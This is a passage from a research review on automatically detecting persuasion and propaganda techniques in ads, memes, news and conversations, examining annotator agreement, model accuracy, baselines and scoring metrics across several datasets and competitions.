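Other projects use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but can handle many annotators and several labels per item. *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation* (Stefanovitch and Piskorski, 2023) reports an alpha of 0.34 among about 40 annotators who labelled news in six languages. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023) reports 0.76 for two annotators of posts that mix languages. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*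 (2026) uses F1, which does not correct for chance, to measure how far the passages that annotators marked in Indian news overlap.

Discussion between annotators can raise agreement a great deal. When Jose and colleagues first sorted news articles into propaganda and non-propaganda, two pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.62 and 0.60. They reviewed their disagreements, labelled the articles again, and reached 0.87 and 0.84. Some of that rise may come from better understanding, and some from annotators giving way to a colleague.

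*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audits everyday conversations with AI models. Two experts labelled 53 AI responses from a list of 40 techniques, and the paper reports only their agreement after discussion. Their kappa was 0.85 pooled over all labels but 0.60 as a plain average across techniques, which suggests that they agreed well on the common techniques and less well on rare ones. With 53 responses, many techniques could have appeared only once or twice.

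In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, three language models labelled the same 10,600 turns from the charity conversations. They gave each turn either one of the 41 strategies or one of nine labels for things like greetings. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from a kappa of 0.38 to 0.54, and all three chose the same label for 34% of turns. One model found guilt appeals in 104 conversations and the others in 35 and 36, but all three found them in the same conversation only 16 times.

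| Source | Who is compared | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Four assistants | Cohen's kappa | 0.55 |
| *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* | Two pairs of annotators, before discussion | Gamma | 0.24 and 0.28 |
| Same corpus | Each annotator with the final labels | Gamma | 0.39–0.74 |
| *SemEval-2020 Task 11* | Annotators with the final labels | Gamma | 0.6 |
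| *ProBel* | Annotators with the final labels | Gamma | 0.55 (Arabic), 0.54 (English) |
| Stefanovitch and Piskorski | About 40 annotators, before discussion | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.34 |
| *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* | Two annotators | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.76 |
| *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* | Each annotator with the final labels | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.56–0.91 |
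| *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* | Pairs of annotators, 20 articles | Overlap F1 | 0.63 |
| Jose and colleagues | Experts' counts of six techniques in AI-written articles | Weighted kappa | 0.30–0.78 |
| Poungpeth and colleagues | Two experts, AI responses, after discussion | Cohen's kappa | 0.60 average, 0.85 pooled |
| Same study | Two experts, Reddit comments, after discussion | Cohen's kappa | 0.91 average, 0.91 pooled |
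| *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* | Pairs of models | Cohen's kappa | 0.38–0.54 |

Very few of these rows are comparable. Gamma is lower when annotators mark different passages, so 0.28 for news does not mean that those annotators understood their labels half as well as the advertising assistants did. The weighted kappa is based on how many times each expert found a technique in an article, with partial credit for close counts. Two experts could therefore mark entirely different sentences as appeals to fear and still agree perfectly, as long as their counts matched.

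Even the rows that use ordinary kappa come from different tasks. The advertising assistants could choose up to three tactics, while the models had to choose exactly one label for a turn that might contain several. The models' scores also measure only their agreement with each other. An expert who checked the labels on 100 turns accepted 84 of them, but it is easier to agree with a model's answers when reviewing them than when labelling the turns independently. In the conversation audit, 58% of the chosen model's labels matched those of at least one of the two experts.

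### Mistakes or different readings?

Much of the disagreement looks like error. In the news corpus, annotators usually disagreed because one of them had missed a passage, and seldom because they gave it different labels. After discussion, they kept 5,921 of the 11,122 instances that only one person had marked, which suggests that most of these were not just one reader's personal impression.

*Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in memes. An expert reviewed labels that annotators had already discussed and agreed on, and still found 1,102 missed techniques, 706 incorrect labels and 193 passages labelled with the wrong technique. Weekly feedback helped reduce incorrect labels but had less effect on missed techniques.

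Stefanovitch and Piskorski also attribute most disagreement to annotators not following the 60-page guidelines. Some media analysts relied on background knowledge or considered whether a claim was true, although the task was only to identify the technique.

Agreement does not rule out error, because two people can misunderstand a definition in the same way. Bassi and colleagues found no reliable link between how well annotators agreed in a given week and how closely they matched the expert. But a label was "correct" in that study if one expert would have chosen it, and another expert might have read some of the memes differently.

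Other evidence points to real differences between readers. Stefanovitch and Piskorski noticed that cultural background affected what annotators saw as loaded language or name calling. In early trials for *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, ordinary readers were unlikely to call a text propaganda if they shared its views. This may be bias rather than a legitimate alternative reading, but more careful proofreading would not remove it.

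Some labels also require a judgement on which reasonable people differ. To label a change of subject as a red herring, annotators have to decide that it is irrelevant, but *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) notes that one can feel relevant in a complex debate. In Stefanovitch and Piskorski's study, annotators who had marked nearly the same passage disagreed in 50% of cases for red herrings but only 4% for loaded language.

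People disagree even more about whether a message is persuasive. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports an alpha of only 0.15 for ratings of how persuasive an image is when paired with a message. Tactic labels should be less subjective, because annotators mark only the attempt to persuade, whether or not it works.

When assistants disagree about an advertisement, the likely reason depends on the label. An assistant who does not mark "Sunday only" as scarcity has probably overlooked it. An assistant who calls a laughing runner "eager" instead of "cheerful" has made no obvious mistake, because the two labels share a definition. Emotion labels make up more than half of the total, so they could account for much of the disagreement reflected in the agreement score of 0.55. Agreement figures for each tactic would show whether they do, but Kumar and colleagues do not report them.

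The images themselves are probably clear enough to label. In *Sense it with your eyes* (2026), annotators recorded which physical sensations 670 Pitt Ads images evoke. They reached a kappa of 0.83 on the roughly 10% of images that two people labelled independently. The researchers had picked annotators who did well in a trial, which would have raised agreement, but a sensation may also be easier to recognise than an advertiser's intention.

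Researchers could distinguish mistakes from differences in interpretation by giving each annotator some of the same ads again a few weeks later. An annotator who overlooked a deadline will often catch it the second time, while one who sees the runner as eager will probably do so again. Researchers would also need to publish each person's labels alongside the majority vote, as Bassi and colleagues did for their memes.

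## How does a model recognise tactics in an advertising image, and how well?

Before anyone had labelled tactics in ads, researchers tried simpler judgements about persuasive pictures. In *Visual Persuasion*, Joo, Li and colleagues (2014) collected 1,124 news photographs of eight American politicians and trained a model to judge the impression each conveyed. Classifiers detected 15 visible features, including smiles, hand waves and large crowds. A second model used the results to rank photographs of the same politician on nine impressions, such as competence, anger and trustworthiness. Students supplied the correct rankings by comparing pairs of photographs, for example by picking the one in which Barack Obama looked more competent.

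Joo and colleagues scored the model with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau averaged 0.30, so the model ordered about 65% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the classifiers' output with features labelled by hand, tau rose to 0.48, or 74% of pairs. Poor recognition therefore explains part of the error, and gestures were especially hard to recognise. But even with correct features, the model ordered about a quarter of pairs wrongly, so features such as smiles and crowds leave out a good deal of what makes a politician look competent.

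Hussain and colleagues trained the first models on Pitt Ads. They labelled nine visual strategies but reported no classifier for them, only for these tasks:

| Task | Number of options | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Name the topic | 38 | 60% accuracy |
| Name the sentiment | 30 | 28% accuracy |
| Find the symbols | 221 | F1 of 0.16 |
| Find the symbols, after grouping similar ones | 53 | F1 of 0.27 |
| Give the reason to act, in one word | 1,000 | 11% accuracy |
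| Choose the reason from groups of similar answers | 30 | 48% accuracy |

The models were better at naming what an ad was for than at explaining why anyone should buy it, even though the questions about reasons named the action, as in "Why should you buy a dress?" A sentiment classifier trained on general images instead of ads did poorly, and was right for only 7% of ads.

### From an ad to a set of probabilities

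Kumar and colleagues built their tactic detector from several existing models, each of which extracts a different kind of information. The right-hand column shows what each might extract from the running-shoe advertisement.

| Input | How the system obtains it | Possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | A Vision Transformer, a type of image-recognition network, divides a small copy of the ad into patches and summarises them | A bright outdoor scene with one large figure |
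| Objects | An object detector called SSD picks out regions of interest | The runner |
| Captions | A model called DenseCap describes parts of the picture | "A woman running on a beach" |
| Text | Google's text-recognition service reads up to 100 words, and a language model called BERT encodes them | The headline, the two prices and "Sunday only" |
| Symbols | Hussain and colleagues' classifier estimates which ideas the picture stands for | Health and fun |

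The text needs its own input because the copy of the image is only 224 by 224 pixels, and small print such as "Sunday only" would probably be too blurred to read at that size. The symbols are likely to be the least reliable input, given the low scores in the previous table.

The system converts all this into 114 rows of 256 numbers, with 100 of the rows for the text. It then combines the rows by cross-modal attention. For each row, it calculates how relevant every other row is and mixes in information from the most relevant ones. The row for the word "runners" can therefore take in information from the picture of the woman. In Kumar and colleagues' example, an ad for crisps, the words "World Cup" correspond to a silver cup, a stadium and a ball in the picture.

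After two layers of attention, the model reduces the 114 rows to one by taking a weighted average:

*a*ᵣ = exp(*w* · *e*ᵣ) ÷ Σₛ exp(*w* · *e*ₛ)

*o* = Σᵣ *a*ᵣ*e*ᵣ

Here *e*ᵣ is row *r*, *w* is a list of 256 weights learned in training, and *a*ᵣ is row *r*'s share of the average. A final layer turns *o* into one score *z*ₖ for each tactic, and a sigmoid turns each score into a probability, *p*ₖ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*z*ₖ)). For example, a score of 1.05 for scarcity gives a probability of 0.74.

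### Learning from the labels

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called binary cross-entropy loss. For each tactic, *y*ₖ is 1 if the annotators chose it and 0 if they did not:

loss = −Σₖ [*y*ₖ ln *p*ₖ + (1 − *y*ₖ) ln(1 − *p*ₖ)]

The penalty is small when the probability is close to the label and grows quickly when the model is confident and wrong. Suppose the running-shoe advertisement is in the training set. Because of the three-label limit, its labels might be cheerful, social proof and anchoring, without scarcity. With the probabilities used earlier, four of the tactics would contribute these penalties:

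| Tactic | Annotators' label | Model's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | 1 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Anchoring | 1 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Scarcity | 0 | 0.74 | 1.35 |
| Guarantees | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The largest penalty is for detecting scarcity, although the ad contains a deadline. Training on this example would make the model less likely to report scarcity in other ads with deadlines. Such examples must be uncommon, but scarcity is uncommon too, so a handful of them could make the model worse at detecting it.

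The model also learns to write the statement that Pitt Ads workers gave for each ad, such as "I should buy these shoes because millions of runners wear them". Kumar and colleagues reasoned that information about why viewers should act would also help the model identify the tactic. A decoder, the part of the model that generates text, produces the statement from the same combined rows that the tactic detector uses. During training, it receives the correct words so far and predicts the next one.

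### How good is 59%?

The finished model's highest-ranked tactic was correct for 148 of the 250 test ads (59.2%), and at least one of its top three was correct for 212 (84.8%). A tactic counts as correct if it matches any of the ad's labels. The test ads have 363 labels in total, so the 148 correct first guesses cover only 41% of them.

Kumar and colleagues also report a recall of 74.6%, but not the precision or the threshold. A system that reported every tactic for every ad would have a recall of 100%, so the 74.6% is hard to interpret.

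They compare the model with random guessing, whose success rate they put at 6.25% for one guess and 18.75% for three. These figures imply a list of 16 tactics and assume that every ad has a single correct answer. Some ads have two or three labels, so random guessing would be right about 9% of the time with one guess and 26% with three.

A better baseline is a system that ignores the ad and always gives the most common answer. In the first version of the data, annotators found concreteness in 1,007 of the 3,000 ads, so always answering "concreteness" would be right for about 34% of them. The figure for the 250 test ads could be a little higher or lower.

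| Method | Top-1 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, as reported | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| Random guessing, allowing for several labels | about 9% | about 26% |
| Always "concreteness" | about 34% | not applicable |
| Kumar and colleagues' model | 59.2% | 84.8% |

The model beats this simple rule by about 25 percentage points, less than half its lead over the reported chance figure. That lead is still too large to be luck. With 250 test ads, the 95% margin of error on the model's 59.2% is about 6 points either way, so even the bottom of the range is well above the rule's 34%.

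The paper gives no scores for individual labels, so we don't know how well the model finds any particular tactic. Emotions and concreteness make up 3,426 of the 4,466 labels in the first version of the data. The other 1,040 labels could be the only labels on at most 1,040 ads, so at least 1,960 ads, or 65%, must have an emotion or concreteness label. A model that never reported scarcity, authority or social proof could therefore still reach 59%.

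Kumar and colleagues tried to compensate for the uneven labels. They replaced the usual loss with focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples the model already handles well, and top-1 accuracy fell to 56.4%. They treated this as a failure, but top-1 accuracy mostly reflects performance on common tactics. Focal loss might have helped the model find more deadlines and guarantees while losing a few correct guesses of "eager". The macro-averaged F1 would have shown whether it did.

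### Which inputs matter?

Kumar and colleagues tested what each part of the model contributes by removing parts and measuring the model's accuracy again, a method called ablation.

| Version | Top-1 accuracy | Ads correct | Top-3 accuracy | Ads correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 59.2% | 148 | 84.8% | 212 |
| Without symbols | 58.8% | 147 | 81.6% | 204 |
| Without symbols, text and captions | 58.0% | 145 | 78.8% | 197 |
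| Without the action-reason task | 56.4% | 141 | 80.4% | 201 |
| Without captions | 55.6% | 139 | 80.8% | 202 |
| Without captions and symbols | 55.2% | 138 | 80.8% | 202 |
| Without text | 54.8% | 137 | 82.0% | 205 |

The paper reports a "noticeable decrease" when each input is removed, with the biggest losses for text and captions. But every difference in top-1 accuracy is smaller than the 6-point margin, and removing the symbols changed the net result by one ad.

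The margin applies to a single score. Comparing two versions on the same ads can detect smaller differences, depending on how many ads only one version got right. The full model got 11 more ads right than the version without text. That difference would just reach statistical significance if 21 ads were correct only with the text and 10 only without it, but not if the numbers were 40 and 29. The paper doesn't report these counts or how much the scores vary when the same model is retrained.

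One result suggests that chance plays a large part. Without the text, the model got 11 fewer ads right, but without the text, captions and symbols, it got only three fewer right. If the loss of the text really explained the drop of 11, removing two other useful inputs as well should not have made the drop smaller.

The top-3 accuracy results make more sense. The version with all three inputs removed scores lowest, with 15 fewer ads correct than the full model, which is the best evidence in the table that the inputs help. They may do more to get a correct tactic into the top three than to rank it first.

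A model with no text reader, captions or symbols came within three ads of the full model's top-1 score, probably because more than half of the labels describe a tone that is visible in the picture. The words probably matter far more for scarcity and guarantees, and an ablation scored separately for each tactic could test this.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a newer captioning model, BLIP, with a newer object detector, YOLOv5. Top-1 accuracy fell to 58.4%, with two fewer ads labelled correctly. They suggest that BLIP describes too many background objects, which DenseCap ignores. That may be right, but a difference of two ads is too small to need an explanation. They also changed the detector, so any drop may not be due to BLIP.

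More labelled ads would probably improve the model. Its accuracy rose as the training set grew, and the researchers stopped at 2,500 ads because they considered the performance good enough.

### Turning video ads into stories

Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later converted each video ad into a short written story and looked for tactics in the story. Their system picks key frames, describes them with a captioning model, reads any text on the screen and adds the transcript of the speech. It also looks up the company in Wikidata, a public database. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, turns all this into a story of about 230 words. A language model then takes the story and a list of tactics with definitions, and chooses one tactic.

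Singh, Baths and Shah (2024), in *Teaching Human Behavior Improves Content Understanding Abilities Of VLMs*, used the same labels to test whether a model understands content better after learning to predict viewers' reactions, which may contain clues about the content. They started with LLaMA-VID, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. They trained it to predict the likes and comments that 730,000 images and videos had received on Reddit and YouTube, and called the result Behavior-LLaVA.

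The scores below are top-1 accuracy on a list of 12 labels, and a guess is again correct if it matches any of the ad's labels. "Trained" means trained on the tactic labels. The other models worked from instructions alone (zero-shot).

| Model | Input | Trained? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | No | 8.4% |
| InternVideo | Video | Yes | 5.5% |
| VideoMAE | Video | Yes | 11.2% |
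| LLaMA-VID | Video | No | 12.3% |
| Behavior-LLaVA | Video | No | 13.4% |
| Behavior-LLaVA | Video | Yes | 26.2% |
| LLaMA-VID | Video and story | No | 32.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Story | No | 35.0% |
| Behavior-LLaVA | Video and story | No | 36.1% |
| RoBERTa, a small language model | Story | Yes | 64.7% |
| Behavior-LLaVA | Video and story | Yes | 65.0% |

The written story makes by far the biggest difference, raising the trained Behavior-LLaVA's score from 26% to 65%. RoBERTa does almost as well without any video. Training on viewers' comments and likes helps less. Singh and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same images and videos without those reactions, and it scored 58.3% with a story and tactic labels, about 7 points below Behavior-LLaVA.

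Stories may work so well partly because this task is more verbal than the one for still images. The researchers had dropped the emotion labels, and many of their questions to annotators concern things a narrator might say, such as whether the ad mentioned any numbers or whether the offer was available only for a short time. One question, on whether the product was free or discounted, pointed to both reciprocity and foot in the door, so for some ads a model could give either answer and be right.

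The weakest results for video models provide little evidence of how hard the task is. InternVideo scored below random guessing even after training, though a model that always predicted the most common tactic should have beaten random guessing. The training probably failed, perhaps because there were too few examples.

The best scores also come from relatively clear cases. Bhattacharyya and colleagues started with 2,203 videos and removed those with an annotator agreement score below 60%, which left 1,002. An accuracy of 65% on the remaining ads probably overstates how well the models would do on randomly selected television ads.

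A story can also add details that weren't in the ad. In one case, GPT-3.5 turned a Netflix commercial featuring Selena Gomez into a trailer for the *Twilight* films, with Gomez as the star. This might not change the tactic, but an invented award or customer review would. The instructions increase the risk because they call for a coherent narrative even when the ad is a series of unconnected shots.

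### Hidden messages

Naming a tactic leaves much of an ad unexplained. *Understanding Advertisements* (Feng, Li and Ng, 2025) proposes a broader task in which a system names the tactics, locates them and states any message the ad implies. In one example, Albert Einstein holds a packet of Mentos and tells viewers that he eats them. The tactic is a celebrity testimonial, and the implied message is that Mentos will make people as smart as Einstein.

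Another example is an animated image in which a woman walks from an area labelled "your phone" to one labelled "iPhone" and becomes sharper as she moves. A caption such as "a woman is walking" would miss the point that iPhones run more smoothly than other phones. A system has to notice the change between frames and understand that the woman stands for the phone.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a system could work out an advert's message in steps. It would start with what is visible (Einstein and the sweets), add background knowledge (Einstein was clever), and draw intermediate conclusions until it reached the advertiser's main claim. A reviewer could then check each step. Feng and colleagues present only a proposal, with no dataset or model, so their judgement that such inferences were beyond the technology of the time is untested, and models have improved a great deal since.

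The idea also has a precedent in the Pitt Ads statements, which pair an action with a reason. For example, "I should eat Mentos because they will make me as smart as Einstein" contains the whole hidden message. Kumar and colleagues trained their model to write such statements as its second task.

### Asking models to explain video ads

*AdsQA* (2025) is a benchmark of questions about video ads, including how and why an ad uses a particular element to persuade. Models answer in their own words, and a language model then scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o gave fully correct answers to 29.4% of all the questions and at least partly correct answers to 56.6%.

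*AD-MIR* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for this benchmark. In an agent, a model chooses its own next step and calls on tools. This one first makes a searchable record of the video, with scene descriptions, a transcript and character profiles. It searches this record by both meaning and exact wording, so it can find a phrase such as "50% OFF". One tool arranges 64 frames in a single grid to infer what the sequence is meant to achieve. Before the agent answers, it checks its main claims against particular frames and searches again if the evidence is weak.

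On the questions about persuasion, the scores were:

| System | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model | 26.3% | 48.5% |
| AD-MIR using Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.5% | 50.2% |
| o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI | 31.0% | 50.0% |
| DVD, a general video agent, using o1 | 35.9% | 48.5% |
| AD-MIR using o1 | 37.9% | 58.8% |

The extra structure raises o1's score by 7 to 9 points. When Xu and colleagues removed the grid tool from the version with the smaller model, scores on persuasion questions were among those that fell most. Still, the best system got about four in ten persuasion questions entirely wrong.

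These percentages are not comparable with the accuracy figures for tactic labels. An answer such as "the deadline makes viewers afraid of missing the discount" could earn full marks without the word "scarcity", while a one-word answer might earn only half. Free text avoids forcing every ad into a fixed list of tactics, but counting how often advertisers use each tactic becomes harder. The scores also depend on the judge.

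### No scores for the newest models

There appear to be no published results for current general vision-language models on Kumar and colleagues' labels for still images. The zero-shot results for video come from GPT-3.5 and models of a similar age, and o1 is also well behind current models, so all these figures probably underestimate what a new model could do. *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (2025) tests vision-language models on still images, but the task is to judge whether an image is persuasive, not to identify which tactic it uses.

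It would be easy to run the newest models on the 250 test ads, but their scores could be misleadingly high or low. The labels have been public for years, so a model's training data may include them, which could inflate its score. A model working only from the definitions could not infer how the annotators chose between emotion labels such as "active" and "eager", which share a definition, so a low score might reflect unfamiliarity with the annotators' habits more than a failure to understand the ads.

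A human score would help to judge the 59% result, which would look impressive if a new annotator matched the existing labels on the same ads 65% of the time, but poor if they matched 90% of the time. A larger test set would also help, since 1,000 ads would cut the margin of error to about 3 points and include more examples of the rare tactics.

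## How well are persuasion techniques found in text and memes?

Results for text are more detailed than for advertising images. Since 2020, dozens of research teams have entered SemEval competitions on detecting propaganda techniques in news and memes. Some organisers also publish a score for each technique.

### One sentence, three tasks

*Analyzing Persuasive Strategies in Meme Texts* (Nayak and Kosseim, 2024) quotes a line from a meme in the 2024 competition: "Don't expect a broken government to fix itself." Its official labels are loaded language, slogans and name calling.

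The simplest task is to label the whole text. A model reads the sentence and names those three techniques, without showing which words use them.

A harder task is to mark the words as well. An annotator might mark "broken" as loaded language, "broken government" as name calling and the whole sentence as a slogan. Models often find roughly the right place, so Dimitrov and colleagues gave partial credit for overlap:

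precision = (1 ÷ |*S*|) Σ |*s* ∩ *t*| ÷ |*s*|

recall = (1 ÷ |*T*|) Σ |*s* ∩ *t*| ÷ |*t*|

Here *S* is the set of passages the model marks, *T* is the set the annotators marked, and the sums cover every pair of passages *s* and *t* with the same technique, with length measured in characters. Suppose the model marks only "broken" as name calling. All six characters lie inside the annotators' 17, so precision for that technique is 1, recall is 6 ÷ 17, or 0.35, and F1 is 0.52. If the model marks exactly the right words but labels them as a smear, it gets no credit for them.

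The task designed for memes is to label text and image together. A general complaint becomes an attack on a person when it appears over a photograph of a particular politician, and annotators might then add the smears label. In the 950 memes that Dimitrov and colleagues collected, annotators found smears in 263 when they read only the text and in 602 when they also saw the picture. Loaded language barely changed, from 489 memes to 492, because it depends on wording.

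### Four competitions

| Year | Material | Languages | Techniques | Task | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | News | English | 14 | Find passages without naming the technique | F1 of 0.52 |
| 2020 | News | English | 14 | Name the technique in a passage already marked | F1 of 0.62 |
| 2021 | Text of memes | English | 20 | Label the text | F1 of 0.59 |
| 2021 | Text of memes | English | 20 | Mark the words and name the technique | F1 of 0.48 |
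| 2021 | Memes with pictures | English | 22 | Label the meme | F1 of 0.58 |
| 2023 | News | Nine | 23 | Label each paragraph | Close to the 2025 Slavic results |
| 2024 | Text of memes | English, Bulgarian, Macedonian, Arabic | 20 | Label the text | Hierarchical F1 of 0.75 in English |
| 2024 | Memes with pictures | Same four | 22 | Label the meme | Hierarchical F1 of 0.70 in English for the third-placed team |

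In the 2019 competition, teams had to find passages and name 18 techniques in a single step, and the best F1 was 0.25. Because of that poor result, *SemEval-2020 Task 11* split the work in two so that teams could concentrate on one step at a time. Its 0.62 measures how well a system names the technique in a passage that people have already marked, so it is weak evidence of how well the same system would do on an unmarked article. The organisers found a bug in their scoring software after the 2020 competition, though they say the correct ranking is not significantly different.

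ApplicaAI, the team that did best at naming techniques, added to the small corpus by having its model label new text and then training on those labels too. Other teams tuned their systems too closely to the development set. One of them ranked first at finding passages on that set, with a score of 0.53, but 25th on the test set, with 0.36.

MinD, the winning team on meme text in 2021, trained five language models on the 2020 news articles and then on the memes, and averaged their predictions. Its micro-averaged F1, which pools all techniques, was 0.59, but its macro-averaged F1 was 0.29. A system that labeled every meme "loaded language" would have had a micro-averaged F1 of 0.37 and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.03.

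Pooled F1 and macro-averaged F1 can rank the same system very differently. On memes with pictures, one team came 14th of 15 on pooled F1, below a baseline that always gives the same answer, but second on macro-averaged F1. Someone who wants to catch rare techniques might prefer that system to most of those ranked above it on pooled F1.

### Partial credit for a related label

The 2024 competition arranged its techniques in a hierarchy and scored systems with hierarchical F1. Before comparing the two sets of labels, the scorer adds every broader category that each label belongs to, apart from the root that all of them share. If *T̂*ᵢ is the expanded set of correct labels for meme *i* and *P̂*ᵢ is the expanded set of predictions, then:

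hierarchical precision = Σᵢ |*P̂*ᵢ ∩ *T̂*ᵢ| ÷ Σᵢ |*P̂*ᵢ|

hierarchical recall = Σᵢ |*P̂*ᵢ ∩ *T̂*ᵢ| ÷ Σᵢ |*T̂*ᵢ|

Hierarchical F1 combines these in the usual way. In a simplified hierarchy, name calling and smears are personal attacks, and personal attacks are appeals to character. Loaded language is an appeal to emotion, and slogans are a form of justification, which is an appeal to reason. Suppose a model labels the sentence about broken government as loaded language and smears.

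| | Ordinary scoring | Hierarchical scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Loaded language, slogans, name calling | The same three, plus emotion, justification, reason, personal attack and character |
| Predicted labels | Loaded language, smears | The same two, plus emotion, personal attack and character |
| Labels in common | 1 | 4 |
| Precision | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 |
| Recall | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50 |
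| F1 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

The same answer scores 0.40 under one rule and 0.62 under the other. The hierarchical rule is reasonable, because confusing a smear with name calling is a smaller mistake than confusing it with a slogan. But it means the rise from 0.59 in 2021 to 0.75 in 2024 can't be read as a 16-point improvement. The number of memes available for training also grew from 687 to 7,000, and the test memes were new.

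Even within 2024, scores for different languages are hard to compare. On memes with pictures, the organisers' baseline scored 0.45 in English, 0.49 in Arabic and 0.56 in Macedonian. *BCAmirs at SemEval-2024 Task 4* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2024) reports that its system came third in English with 0.70 and first in Arabic with 0.53. Although the system ranked higher in Arabic, it beat the baseline by only 4 points there, compared with 26 in English.

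Some comparisons within one test set are more informative. Abaskohi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe each meme, then gave the description and the meme's text to a smaller model, RoBERTa. Adding the description raised hierarchical F1 on the development set from 0.67 with the text alone to 0.70, and adding a direct encoding of the image raised it to 0.71. The text and image without the description scored only 0.65. Similarly, models did much better on video advertisements when given a written account of what was on the screen.

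Nayak and Kosseim tried to make up for the shortage of examples of rare techniques by having ChatGPT paraphrase the training examples. In one test, paraphrases raised F1 for bandwagon from 0.17 to 0.29 but lowered it for repetition from 0.56 to 0.31, probably because a paraphrase that varies the wording removes the repetition but is still labeled as repetition. Using paraphrases to balance the number of examples across techniques worked better than just adding more paraphrases, and raised the team's English test score from 0.57 to 0.62.

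### Learning from whether a request succeeded

Chen and Yang collected about 108,000 requests for loans and pizzas, but annotators labelled only 4% of the sentences. To make up for this, their "weakly supervised" model also learns from unlabelled sentences and from each request's outcome.

The model works in three steps:

1. An encoder reads a sentence and guesses its tactic, *y*. It also produces a list of numbers, *z*, that stands for the rest of the content.
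2. A decoder tries to rebuild the sentence from *y* and *z*, which gives the model something to learn from sentences that nobody has labelled.
3. A predictor reads *y* and *z* for every sentence in the request and estimates the outcome, *t*.

For a request without sentence labels, training tries to maximise this quantity, averaged over the model's guesses for *y* and *z*:

log *p*(*t* | *y*, *z*) + Σⱼ log *p*(*s*ⱼ | *y*ⱼ, *z*ⱼ) − Σⱼ KL(*z*ⱼ) − Σⱼ KL(*y*ⱼ)

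The first term rewards the model for predicting the outcome, and the second for reconstructing each sentence *s*ⱼ. The KL terms penalise guesses more the further they are from the probabilities the model assigns before processing the sentence, which reflect, for example, how common each tactic usually is. When annotators have labelled a sentence, their label replaces the guess, and the model is also rewarded for predicting that label.

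For example, an unlabelled loan request might contain the sentence "I'll send back $220 on Friday". The model might first label this sentence as evidence (a plain fact) and predict that the request will fail, when in fact the writer gets the loan. If requests that promise repayment usually succeed, the model can reduce its error by changing the label to reciprocity.

The table gives macro-averaged F1 when the researchers used only 20 requests with labelled sentences from each site. LSTM is an older kind of language network than BERT.

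| Model | Learns from unlabelled sentences? | Learns from outcomes? | Kiva loans | Reddit pizzas | Reddit loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | No | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| LSTM with sentence rebuilding | Yes | No | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| The same with outcomes | Yes | Yes | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| BERT | No | No | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Full model with BERT | Yes | Yes | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

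The full model beats BERT by 6 to 10 points when labels are scarce, and by 1 to 4 points with all the available labels. The outcomes seem to contribute very little. Adding them to the model that already rebuilt sentences raised F1 by less than one point on every site, which is within the margin of error. Most of the benefit probably comes from the unlabelled sentences.

The outcome predictions were also weak. The full model correctly predicted whether someone would get a pizza 67.8% of the time. About 70% of pizza requests fail, so always predicting failure would have done at least as well if the test requests were typical. Predictions this weak provide little information about the individual sentences.

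### Prompting a large model or training a small one

Teams in the early competitions fine-tuned pre-trained language models, which means they trained them further on labelled examples. A large language model can also work zero-shot, from written definitions of the techniques instead of labelled examples. The best recent comparison comes from *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025), a competition on parliamentary debates in four Slavic languages and non-parliamentary texts in Russian. Each system had to decide whether a paragraph contained any of 25 techniques, and then name the ones it found.

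For comparison, the table includes the calculated F1 score of a system that labels every paragraph as containing the technique. If a share *p* of the paragraphs actually contain it, that score is 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*).

| Language | Paragraphs with a technique | Detection: always "yes" | Detection: best system | Naming: best macro F1 | Naming: best micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 54% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
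| Croatian | 46% | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Polish | 63% | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Russian | 75% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Slovene | 32% | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

How well systems detect persuasion techniques varies by language. Piskorski and colleagues call detection "a relatively simple task", with scores around 0.9, which is fair for Slovene and Croatian. In Russian, the best system did barely better than one that didn't use the text.

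Naming the techniques remained much harder, and no system reached 0.5 on either measure. The organisers saw only modest gains over earlier competitions, including SemEval's in 2023, and judged performance too low to be usable even for the easier techniques.

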